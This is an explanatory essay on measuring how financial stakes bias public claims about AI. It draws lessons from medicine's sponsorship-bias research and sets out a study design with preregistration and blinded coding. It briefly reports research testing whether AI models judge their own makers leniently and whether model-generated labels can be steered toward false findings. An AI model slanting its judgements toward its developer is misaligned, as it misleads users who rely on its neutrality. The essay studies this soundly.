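# Measuring how financial interests shape claims about AI capabilities and risk

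## Financial interests in AI and the claims they may shape

Many people who speak publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) gain or lose money depending on what others believe about it. Founders and employees of AI companies hold shares, chipmakers sell those companies hardware, investors own stakes in both, and many academics depend on company grants or computing. Critics have books and newsletters to sell. Each camp accuses the others of "talking their book", a finance phrase for offering opinions that raise the value of one's own holdings. Whether money influences what people say about AI is an empirical question, and knowing who owns what is not enough to answer it.

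Part of the difficulty is that one statement can serve several purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that its new model Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Nolan (2026) reported this as a warning, with Anthropic restricting access to give defenders time to harden their systems. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that accusation from the head of rival company OpenAI. Earlier, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was trying to bend rules to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025) quoted the charge in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the Mythos announcement and argues instead that executives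 who call their products dangerous keep regulators at bay.

Someone who says "this model is dangerous" may be giving a warning, advertising the model, seeking rules that benefit them, or trying to avoid rules. They may be doing more than one of these at once, and the wording does not show which.

### Interest, fit, bias and error

A financial interest is anything through which a speaker gains or loses money if people believe a claim, such as salary, equity, grants, fees, free computing or sales. A conflict of interest is a situation in which a financial interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. The second definition follows the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, in which a committee of the US Institute of Medicine described a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence. For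 example, an engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a financial interest when talking about AI over dinner, but also has a conflict of interest when advising a legislature, even if the advice is honest. The committee left motives out of its definition because outsiders can seldom establish them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive.

The committee singled out money because it is easier to count, and so easier to regulate fairly, not because it corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. Bero and Grundy (2016) draw a sharper distinction between financial and other interests in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. They point out that a researcher can sell shares but cannot discard scientific training. They also argue that a financial conflict pushes in a consistent direction within a given set of circumstances, which in medicine is towards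 the sponsor's product, whereas a desire for fame may lead a scientist to either side of a dispute. They cite a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge thought the cigarette company's well-paid experts less biased than the plaintiff's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the subject.

The same confusion occurs in AI. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, said that the people who call such networks overhyped are mainly believers in an older, rule-based kind of AI. He may be right, but loyalty to a theory is not a financial interest, and Hinton has a similar loyalty to neural networks, the approach that prevailed.

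Someone who accuses a speaker of talking their book usually runs four separate matters together. The speaker may have an interest, which payrolls and share registers can show before the speaker opens their mouth. The claim may fit the interest, in that the speaker would profit if people believed it. The interest may have biased the claim, in that the speaker would have said something else without it. And the claim may be wrong. A little notation keeps the last two apart. Let *c* be the claim as made, *c₀* the claim that the same person would have made with no money at stake, and *x* the truth. Then

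*c* − *x* = (*c* − *c₀*) + (*c₀* − *x*)

The left side is the total error. The first bracket is the bias that the financial interest causes, and the second is the error from everything else, such as ignorance, temperament and luck. Suppose a founder predicts that AI will pass some test in 2028, but would have said 2030 without owning shares. If AI passes the test in 2028, the prediction is exactly right even though the shares biased it by two years. A retired professor with no stake who predicted 2033 would be five years off without any bias from a financial interest.

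Bias is hard to measure mostly because nobody ever observes *c₀*. The obvious substitute is to compare people who have a stake with people who have none, but the groups may have differed beforehand, since optimists about AI are more likely to take jobs at AI companies. The groups also differ in what they know, and the people with the most to gain are often the ones who know the most. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead.

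Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and announced that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." As evidence, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credited him for the sacrifice but complained that the warning was vague, with no documents or specific incidents that a regulator could act on. Both points are valid. Giving up the shares weakens the suspicion that money shaped the claim, but it does not show whether the claim is true.

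### Who holds which stake

In ordinary use, hype means inflated promises. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes it as a strategy in which companies and investors use excessive promises to secure money and influence. Measurement needs a narrower definition that leaves out intention. Hype is a claim that overstates what AI can do, how fast it will improve or how dangerous it is, relative to a stated standard, and dismissal is a claim that understates any of these relative to the same standard. An exaggerated warning is therefore hype, as is an exaggerated sales pitch, and a speaker can hype capability while dismissing danger.

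| Who | What is at stake | Pull towards hype | Pull towards dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company founders and staff with equity | Share value, sales, freedom from costly rules | Overstate capability and pace to investors; overstate danger if it advertises power or brings rules that hurt rivals | Understate danger to regulators and cautious customers |
| Chipmakers | Hardware sales | Overstate capability and future demand | Understate dangers that might lead to limits on sales |
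| Investors in AI | Value of holdings | Overstate capability and pace | Understate danger where rules would cut returns |
| Short sellers | Profit when AI shares fall | Overstate danger that could bring lawsuits or bans | Understate capability and pace |
| Consultancies | Fees for advice on AI | Overstate pace, so that clients feel late; overstate risk, to sell protection | Understate danger when selling adoption |
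| Academics who depend on company computing or grants | Continued access and money | Overstate the promise of the funder's approach | Understate harm from the funder's products |
| Groups that depend on philanthropists with AI holdings | The next grant | Overstate danger if the donor gives for safety; overstate capability if the donor's holdings gain | Understate danger if rules would hurt the holdings |
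| Firms whose business AI threatens | Customers, share price | Overstate danger, to win protection | Understate capability, to calm shareholders |
| Critics who sell books or newsletters | Sales and subscriptions | Overstate danger for readers who want alarm | Understate capability for readers who want debunking |

These rows are predictions about incentives and don't show whether anyone gives way to them. The rows on short sellers, consultancies and threatened firms are based only on how each earns its money, while others are supported by visible cases. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, describes academics drawn towards company laboratories because universities struggle to pay for computing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) names the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz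 and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as funders of Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation. On the opposing side, according to *The Influence Machine*, $20 million from the AI company Anthropic helps to fund Public First Action, a group that supports pro-safety candidates.

Every row has entries in both columns, which differs from the pattern in medicine. A drug company wants its drug to look effective and safe to almost everyone, whereas an AI company may want its model to look formidable to investors and harmless to regulators. With a model like Mythos, both descriptions concern the same skill, because the ability to find software flaws is what the company sells and also what makes the model dangerous.

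OpenAI's record on legislation shows that a company's financial stake does not determine its position either. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the company first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, then dropped it and endorsed a much stronger one, though its business had not changed. Its stake is compatible with at least two explanations. OpenAI may have been responding to its employees, who had complained in between, or it may have decided that a state law it could accept was a good model for a federal one.

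If a company's warnings and its reassurances are both taken as signs of self-interest, no statement could count against the charge. Bero and Grundy suggest a remedy by requiring an interest's effect to have a consistent direction only within a given set of circumstances. A researcher therefore has to specify the stake, the audience and the kind of claim, and write down which way the financial interest should shift claims, before reading any statements.

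### What each side alleges

Critics who agree on little else accuse AI companies of exaggerating the technology's risks. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of human extinction "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) and suggested that some companies hope for regulation that would favour them. Earlier that year, according to TechSpot, he called the intentions of chief executives who ask for more regulation "deeply conflicted". Cal Newport's *Dear AI Companies* accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on how its own trucks might burst into flames. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that cigarette makers sowed doubt about harm, while AI companies flood the debate with possible future harms.

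Quanta Magazine (2026) examines a frightening story in the system card for GPT-4, the document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. It finds that the card left out human prompts and interventions that helped produce the story. The article also notes that companies publish these cards voluntarily and that a frightening one may be excellent advertising.

Anthropic's leaders reject the charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the public dislikes AI because people have long distrusted companies and governments, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the promised benefits (quoted in Willison,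 2026).

Other critics think financial interests lead people in the industry to downplay AI's risks. Kumar (2025), in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*, quotes Hinton as saying that many people in big companies are "downplaying the risk publicly", and Fortune reports Hinton's view that short-term profits drive the research. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accuses Brockman of paying to block safety laws through Leading the Future. OpenAI replies that it neither funds nor directs Leading the Future.

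*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook, familiar from tobacco and climate change, in which an industry calls for more evidence to postpone regulation, and they see something similar in current debates. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued for keeping existing rules until the added risks of AI are clear. Of the seventeen signatories of an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, five had company affiliations that the article did not list, among them a vice president at Meta and several company founders. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp.

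Most of these accusations show only that someone has a financial interest and has made a claim that fits it. Two go slightly further, because the omission in the GPT-4 card is relevant to accuracy and the unlisted affiliations are relevant to disclosure. Neither shows what the people concerned would have said without the money. The accusers also have financial interests, which are a reason to check their allegations but not to assume they are false. Altman's company competes with Anthropic, Huang's sells chips to both, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

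### Which claims an outcome can check

A forecast can be checked if it names an event and a date, and if people can agree afterwards whether the event happened. No one can score it before that date, which gives some protection to the long-range promises that Belsunces Gonçalves calls deep hype, and equal protection to predictions that AI will never be able to do something.

A capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do now, can be tested immediately by anyone with access to the system. For an unreleased model, the company may be the only party able to run the test.

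Risk statements, which concern present or possible harm from AI, or the absence of harm, are the hardest to check. Statements about present harm can be checked against evidence like any other factual claim, but probabilities of rare catastrophes mostly cannot. Axios reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Suppose one speaker puts it at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, and humanity survives the decade. The first speaker gave survival a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999, so an observer who initially found them equally credible would now favour the second by only 53 to 47. If humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. A study of such statements therefore has to look for indirect signs, such as whether a speaker's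 estimate changes with the audience.

The order of work depends largely on how easily each kind of claim can be checked. Medicine comes first because it has the longest record of measuring how sponsorship affects results. The next steps are to design a study that can distinguish bias from other explanations and to identify who has a financial interest. Testing can then begin with forecasts, because groups of speakers differ in what they predict and outcomes can show which were closer. Capability claims come next, followed by statements about risk, where researchers can test the hypothesis that talk of danger helps sell AI. How far to discount an interested speaker's claims, and which disclosure rules or stronger safeguards are worth having, depend on the results.

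## How medicine measured sponsorship bias and what it found

Medical researchers have a workable substitute for the unobservable claim *c₀*. Teams with public or charitable funding have often tested the same drug as a company-funded team, or a similar one, so researchers can compare the two sets of studies. If the results or conclusions of the company-funded studies consistently favour the funder, the pattern is called sponsorship bias. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) reports that researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of trials.

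### The standard protocol

Comparing industry-sponsored trials with others requires a question whose answer affects someone's finances. In *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2014) planned such a study of abdominal surgery. They excluded trials comparing ways of repairing a hernia, because no company profits from the answer. They also criticised earlier work for sampling only a few prominent journals, which may not represent the field, and planned a systematic search instead.

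After collecting the studies, the researchers sort them by funder. Two people independently read each study and code its results (what the data showed) separately from its conclusions (what the authors made of the data), because a sponsor may influence either one. A third person settles disagreements. The researchers then calculate the share of studies in each group that favour the product. Dividing one group's share by the other's gives the risk ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the funder made no difference.

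*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) collected 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. The results below exclude four reviews funded by competing industries and are simple enough to work through by hand.

| Funder of the review | Favourable results | Unfavourable results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
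| Artificial sweetener industry | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No known industry funder | 1 | 22 | 23 |

The risk ratio is (3/4) ÷ (1/23) = 0.75 ÷ 0.0435 = 17.25. To see how far chance could have moved it, take the natural logarithm, which is 2.85, and calculate its standard error from the counts:

√(1/3 − 1/4 + 1/1 − 1/23) ≈ 1.02

The log ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors runs from 0.85 to 4.85, which converts to a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.3 to 127 for the ratio itself. The interval is so wide because only one of the 23 reviews was favourable. If two had been, the ratio would have been 8.6. Thirteen of the 23 disclosed no funding source, so some of them may have had industry money.

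For conclusions, the same reviews give a ratio of only about 1.5, since all four sponsored reviews reached favourable conclusions but so did 15 of the 23 others. Much of the drop from the ratio for results comes from the coding rules. Mandrioli and colleagues called a review's results favourable only if they were favourable in every population it covered. They called its conclusions favourable even if the reviewers merely judged the evidence inconclusive, because that verdict suits a manufacturer whose product is under suspicion. Both rules are defensible, but the first tends to raise the ratio for results and the second to lower the ratio for conclusions. Mandrioli and colleagues fixed their rules beforehand, whereas a researcher who chose them after reading the reviews could get almost any answer.

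To combine many comparisons, researchers average the logarithms of the risk ratios, give more weight to those with smaller standard errors, and convert the average back into a ratio.

### The Cochrane reviews

The best-known pooled figures come from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues, 2012) covered 48 papers that had each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The 2017 update added 27 papers, for a total of 75. The table gives risk ratios for industry-sponsored studies against the rest, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

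| Outcome | 2012 (48 papers) | 2017 (75 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.24 (1.14 to 1.35) | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.87 (1.54 to 2.27) | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.31 (1.20 to 1.44) | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.01) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones do. The difference is real but modest, and a reader who dismissed every sponsored trial would discard much sound evidence. The figure for harms is much less certain. It looked large in 2012, when it was based on three papers, but with a fourth the interval widened to include no difference. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very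 low for harms. They also found 19 papers that compared the size of the treatment effect by sponsor, but these reported it too differently for the results to be pooled.

It is safer to take these numbers from the reviews themselves, because later citations can differ. Probst and colleagues cite the 2012 review for a ratio of 1.32 (1.21 to 1.44), which does not match the figure for results in that review's abstract. The National Academies' workshop record, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), describes the 2017 review as finding that industry studies were "about 30 times more likely" to report that a drug works. The review's own figure is 27 per cent more often, so somebody probably turned a percentage into a multiple.

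### Why the effect ranges from modest to huge

The workshop record also includes Lisa Bero's description of an early study. Bero, a professor of medicine and public health who co-wrote both Cochrane reviews, worked with a colleague to compare published reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke. They recorded each review's topic, year, sponsor and whether it was peer reviewed. Only the sponsor was associated with the review's conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were almost 90 times as high for reviews with tobacco funding, one of the largest figures in this literature.

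Part of the gap between 1.27 and 90 comes from the difference between risk ratios and odds ratios. Odds are the favourable cases divided by the unfavourable ones, and when an effect is strong or the outcome is common, an odds ratio is much further from 1 than a risk ratio. In the sweetener table, the odds are 3 to 1 in one group and 1 to 22 in the other, so the odds ratio is 66, while the risk ratio is 17.25. The two measures also differ when the effect is smaller. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports an odds ratio of 2.9 for trials with only industry funding compared with trials with mixed funding. Results were favourable in 279 of 303 trials in the first group and 85 of 106 in the second, so the risk ratio is only 1.15.

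Risk ratios also have an upper limit. If 80 per cent of independent trials favour a drug, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, even if every sponsored trial favours it. Only one in 23 of the independent sweetener reviews had favourable results, so the ratio could have been as high as 23.

The rest of the difference is probably real, and I would put most weight on how much freedom the authors have.

The larger ratios tend to come from reviews, where the author decides which studies deserve weight, whereas a drug trial usually follows a written protocol under rules that regulators enforce. Mandrioli and colleagues cite one comparison in which reviewers with financial ties to food companies were five times as likely as others to find no link between sugary drinks and weight gain. Primary studies of food can also strongly favour the sponsor. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition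 Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer funded the work.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because "industry-funded" can lump together companies with opposite interests. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarises the part of the 2012 Cochrane review that separated them. In trials that compared two drugs directly, those paid for by the maker of the drug under test were 4.64 times as likely to favour it as those paid for by the maker of the rival drug (2.08 to 10.32). A review of 542 psychiatric studies found the same pattern. Results were positive in 78 per cent of studies when the drug's manufacturer paid, 48 per cent when no drug company did, and 28 per cent when a competitor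 did. Comparing rival sponsors is more persuasive than comparing industry with everyone else, because the sponsors are companies with similar skills and resources, and the results still differ according to who paid. AI companies that test each other's models make the same comparison possible.

In some fields, industry funding shows no clear association with positive results. Probst and colleagues list 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a significant association and six did not. In one orthopaedic sample, 86 per cent of industry-funded studies were positive, compared with 24 per cent of independent ones. But in a sample of head and neck cancer trials, 35 per cent of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 51 per cent of independent ones, a difference that chance could explain.

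The pattern was stranger in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the independent work. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, against 21 of 28 others. One possible reason for the smaller industry estimates is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates the drug's effect in animals, so a financial interest can favour accuracy at one stage and optimism at the next.

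### Five ways in which a sponsor can shape the evidence

A sponsor can influence the evidence by choosing which questions to fund, without interfering in any study. Bero told the workshop that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Five tobacco companies paid for a Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, but none focused on secondhand smoke. The standard protocol does not detect this kind of influence because it compares answers to the same question.

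Sponsors can also choose a convenient comparator, the treatment they test their own against. In a trial published in 2000, Merck compared its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with naproxen, from an older class of drugs known to damage the gut. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, thinks the sponsor's interests probably influenced that choice. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcers, but their risk of a heart attack was five times as high (confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The trial report suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it. For Sterne, the useful question was which of the many available painkillers offered the best balance of benefit and harm, which a trial of only two could not answer.

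A trial may also use a weak comparator because of another company's financial interest. PLOS Blogs' *There’s Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* discusses tafamidis, a heart drug that costs over $250,000 a year in the United States. Researchers at Germany's health technology agency say that the drug's manufacturers have not supplied it for trials of potential competitors, and that buying it would add about €40 million a year to the cost of a medium-sized German trial. Some developers therefore test their drugs against a placebo in countries where patients cannot get tafamidis, so their trials do not show which drug is better.

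Most trials measure several outcomes, and a company can report only the ones that came out well. Bero and her collaborators compared a company's internal documents with the published literature on gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain. Among 19 industry-sponsored trials, they found selective reporting of outcomes in four papers and selective analysis in 11. In some cases a statistically significant outcome had replaced the main outcome the researchers had specified in advance, and a reader with only the published paper would have had little chance of noticing.

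Seven of the 19 gabapentin trials were never published. In antidepressant research, non-publication distorted the evidence across the whole field. Companies submit their trials to regulators whether or not they publish them, so outsiders can compare the regulators' records with the journals. According to Sismondo, positive antidepressant trials were much more likely to be published, and companies often published them more than once by splitting or combining the data. Doctors who relied on journals saw much stronger evidence for the drugs than regulators did.

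Finally, authors can draw conclusions that their data do not support. Documents from a lawsuit against Forest Laboratories showed that company employees had managed the research on its antidepressant citalopram, and that the published claims about efficacy and safety were inconsistent with the trial data. The Cochrane ratio of 0.83 for agreement between results and conclusions suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* compared the conclusions of 370 trials by funding source, adjusting for how well each treatment worked and its side effects. The odds that authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice were 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding.

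In several of these cases the company did much more than fund the research. Sismondo estimates that 70 to 75 per cent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent researchers, and says that companies usually design, analyse and draft the studies. Comparing sponsored with independent research therefore largely means comparing who controls the work. An AI company that tests its own model and writes the report has at least as much control.

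### Is funding itself a bias?

Reviewers of medical evidence normally grade trials with a checklist. It covers whether patients were assigned to treatments truly at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment (blinding), and how many patients dropped out. The 2017 Cochrane review found no difference between industry-sponsored studies and others on most of these items. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, with a risk ratio of 1.25 for a satisfactory rating. The review concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks cannot explain.

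Quality checks do sometimes detect a difference. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008) scored the quality of 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier trials) on a seven-point scale. The median was 2.5 for those with industry support and 6 for those with non-profit support or none. But the second group included nine Cochrane reviews, and when all Cochrane reviews were removed from the comparison, the medians were 2 and 3. Jørgensen and colleagues all worked at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, which is also an interest, though not obviously a financial one.

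Sterne, a medical statistician, argued in 2013 that the checklist should not include a trial's funder. Company trials tend to have experienced staff and well-documented procedures, and he saw little evidence that their methods were worse or that fraud was more common. He attributed the problem to the choice of comparator, selective reporting and unpublished studies. In the case of the influenza drug Tamiflu, he saw little sense in marking the published trials as biased, because the fault lay in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly left out negative trials. He wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely and to treat heavy company funding as a reason to search harder for missing data.

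*Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) goes further and proposes abandoning the concept of funding bias. It argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money introduces systematic error, or produced compelling evidence that it does, and that critics stigmatise private research solely for its origin.

Bero disagrees and has called for assessment tools that take funding into account. She told the University of Sydney (2017) that "we have no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". She had already asked, in UCSF's *Industry Funding Changes Study Results, Research Shows* (2012), whether anyone can trust a favourable review based entirely on sponsored studies. Such a review has no independent studies for comparison, and a checklist that ignores funding would not flag the problem. Sismondo adds that non-industry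 funders have no reason to push results in any consistent direction, so a consistent gap between industry and non-industry results suggests bias on the industry side.

The claim that no mechanism exists is hard to reconcile with the gabapentin and citalopram documents. Sterne's position is stronger because he accepts that the published record is skewed and disputes only where reviewers should record the problem. It is still unclear whether funding affects a trial's result when the question, comparator and reporting are all fair.

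The closest evidence comes from comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, where the treatments and patients are similar. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled 554 meta-analyses containing 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data gave a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials reported larger benefits. If independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20 per cent, commercial trials would typically find a cut of 28 per cent. The difference is small, and non-publication could account for some of it, because the method includes only trials with available results.

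For someone studying AI claims, the label matters less than whether it leads them to look for choices that favor the company. A company can report an accurate benchmark score after choosing an easy test, comparing its model with an outdated rival, or leaving out tests that went badly. Checking whether the test was run correctly would not reveal these choices.

### The size and type of payment

Most of this research records funding only as present or absent. Graham, Karnes and colleagues, in *Evidence for stratified conflicts of interest policies in research contexts*, reviewed 167 studies of how industry funding or authors' conflicts of interest affect medical research, including the 75 in the Cochrane review. None tested whether larger payments go with greater bias. Of the 164 that examined industry funding, only seven distinguished between types of funder or funding in their analysis, and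 another ten collected such details but reduced them to yes or no before the statistical analysis. Only 33 studies examined authors' own conflicts separately, and three of those distinguished between types of conflict.

The categories also overlap, because 35 studies counted an author's employment by a company or some other personal tie as "industry funding". Their results therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of a grant from that of a salary. The most consistent finding was that studies with a company employee as an author were more likely to favour the company, but it came from a few small samples, such as 215 psychiatric studies and 91 studies of asthma products.

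Universities and medical bodies nonetheless set thresholds without this evidence. The US health department lowered its disclosure threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 in 2011. The researcher Hilda Bastian, who wrote the PLOS article, looked again for evidence on the amount and type of sponsorship and found nothing better than the review by Graham and colleagues.

AI researchers therefore cannot use a figure from medicine to decide how much more an equity stake should concern them than a speaking fee. The closest medical equivalent to free computing is a company donating the drug for a trial. Bastian notes that only one study had tested whether such donations affect results. It found no effect but was too small to settle the question.

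## Designing the study: sampling claims and separating bias from other causes

Medical reviewers could compare sponsored studies with independent ones because both had often tested the same drug. Statements about AI rarely address the same question. One person may answer a survey question about jobs, while another predicts on a podcast the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The researcher has to make such statements comparable, then explain any remaining difference between people with a financial stake and people without one.

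### Predictions written in advance

The study starts with a written prediction for each combination of stake, audience and kind of claim. Researchers might predict that staff with equity will give investors earlier dates for AGI than they give anonymously, and that the same staff will describe the danger as smaller when speaking to legislators. Researchers need to work out the direction of the expected bias for each question, because it can differ within one topic. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for the probability that the AI bubble will burst and the probability that current methods will lead to AGI. A bias towards AI companies would lower the first answer and raise the second.

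Researchers can deposit the dated plan in a public registry, which is called preregistration, so that nobody can choose the direction after seeing the data. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) preregistered a test of whether AI models are more lenient toward the companies that made them, and corrected for testing seven companies at once. Without a correction, seven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would raise at least one false alarm about 30 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Under their correction, the strongest of the seven results needs a p-value below 0.05/7, the next below 0.05/6, and so on.

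### Drawing claims from a defined pool

People remember extreme quotes, so a collection of remembered quotes will make any group look extreme. The researcher should instead draw claims from a defined pool that a stranger could reconstruct, such as all papers at one conference in one year, all answers to one survey question, or every earnings call by a fixed list of companies. If the pool is too large to code, the researcher can code a random sample. The researcher should also count the members who made no claim, since a company's staff may avoid a subject.

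Finke and Casper's study shows both the method and the temptation to depart from it. To find negative news stories about AI companies, they searched two years of *New York Times* articles and each day's 30 most upvoted links on Hacker News, a technology forum. Filtering by keyword left 2,429 articles and 3,224 links. An AI model scored these for relevance and possible damage to a company's reputation, and 193 stories remained after duplicates were removed. Finke and Casper added 17 stories after asking four experts whether any important controversy was missing, and another 15 by hand because the search had found only 12 about the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Full texts were unavailable for 19 of the 225, leaving 206.

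The 32 extra stories filled real gaps, but someone added them from memory or by judgement. A study that adds items this way should report its result with and without them.

One prolific speaker can also dominate a sample of claims. A chief executive who repeats a forecast in forty interviews has given one opinion, and counting it as forty will greatly overstate the certainty of the results. The proper unit of analysis is the person, or sometimes the company.

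### Coding with the speaker's name hidden

Before anyone codes the statements, an assistant who will not be coding removes names, employers, product names and phrases such as "our model". Two coders then work independently, using a written guide that defines each category with examples. Deciding whether a statement plays down a risk takes much more judgement than coding a forecast that names a year.

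Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose they sort 200 statements, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: plays down the risk | Coder B: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: plays down the risk | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| Coder A: does not | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Total | 85 | 115 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of 200 statements, so the observed agreement is *pₒ* = 0.80. Coder A chose the first category 47.5 per cent of the time and coder B 42.5 per cent. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on a share of

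*pₑ* = (0.475 × 0.425) + (0.525 × 0.575) ≈ 0.504

and so

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.80 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. The correction for chance matters most with rare categories. If two coders each find 12 predictions of human extinction among 200 statements, but only four are in both sets, they still agree on 92 per cent of all statements, but kappa is only 0.29.

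Two coders can have a high kappa and still share the same error. For example, if both recognise a famous executive's phrasing and distrust that executive, they may misjudge the claim in the same way. Researchers can test the blinding by asking coders to guess each speaker's employer after coding. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

### Language models as coders

A language model can label a hundred thousand statements overnight, and many social scientists now use one instead of student assistants. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, then used the resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31 per cent of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels even with the best models tested, and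 half differed with small models.

Using models' labels led to missed effects more often than to false ones, but a researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the instructions. In this way, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94 per cent of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of a true difference in 68 per cent of cases. Today's models are stronger than those of 2025, which should help somewhat, though accuracy at the task explained only a small part of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Results close to the significance threshold were the least reliable. Models' labels were no safer when human coders agreed closely, so a good kappa between two people doesn't justify leaving the rest of the labelling to a model.

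Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when human and machine labels were mixed without correction. However, a study with so few labels will miss many real effects. Statistical corrections for the mixture also reduce false positives, but they too cause more real effects to be missed. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and its settings in advance and reporting every combination tried.

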